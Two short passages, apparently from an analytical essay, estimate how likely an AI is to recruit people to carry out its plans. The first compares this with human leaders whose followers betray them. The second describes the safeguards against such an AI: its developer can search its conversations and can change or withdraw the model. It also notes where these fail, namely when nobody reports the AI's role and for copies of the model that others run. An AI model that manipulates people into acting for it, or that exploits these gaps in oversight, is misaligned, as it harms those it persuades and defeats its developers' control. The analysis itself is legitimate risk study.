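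Followers of human leaders could also refuse, leave or inform on them, and many did. If researchers counted the plans that failed this way, an estimate based on those leaders already includes the risk of betrayal, and subtracting the full risk would count it twice. Only the additional risk to a remote persuader should be subtracted. For example, a preacher can rent the first hall and collect the first donations himself, whereas an AI without money or tools needs somebody else from the start.

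A chatbot that runs on its developer's servers is also vulnerable because the developer can search its conversations for similar approaches to other people, and can change or withdraw the model for everyone at once. A report about one conversation could therefore expose many others. This safeguard depends on someone recognising the machine's part in the plan and telling the right company, and it does not apply to copies of a model that other people run themselves.
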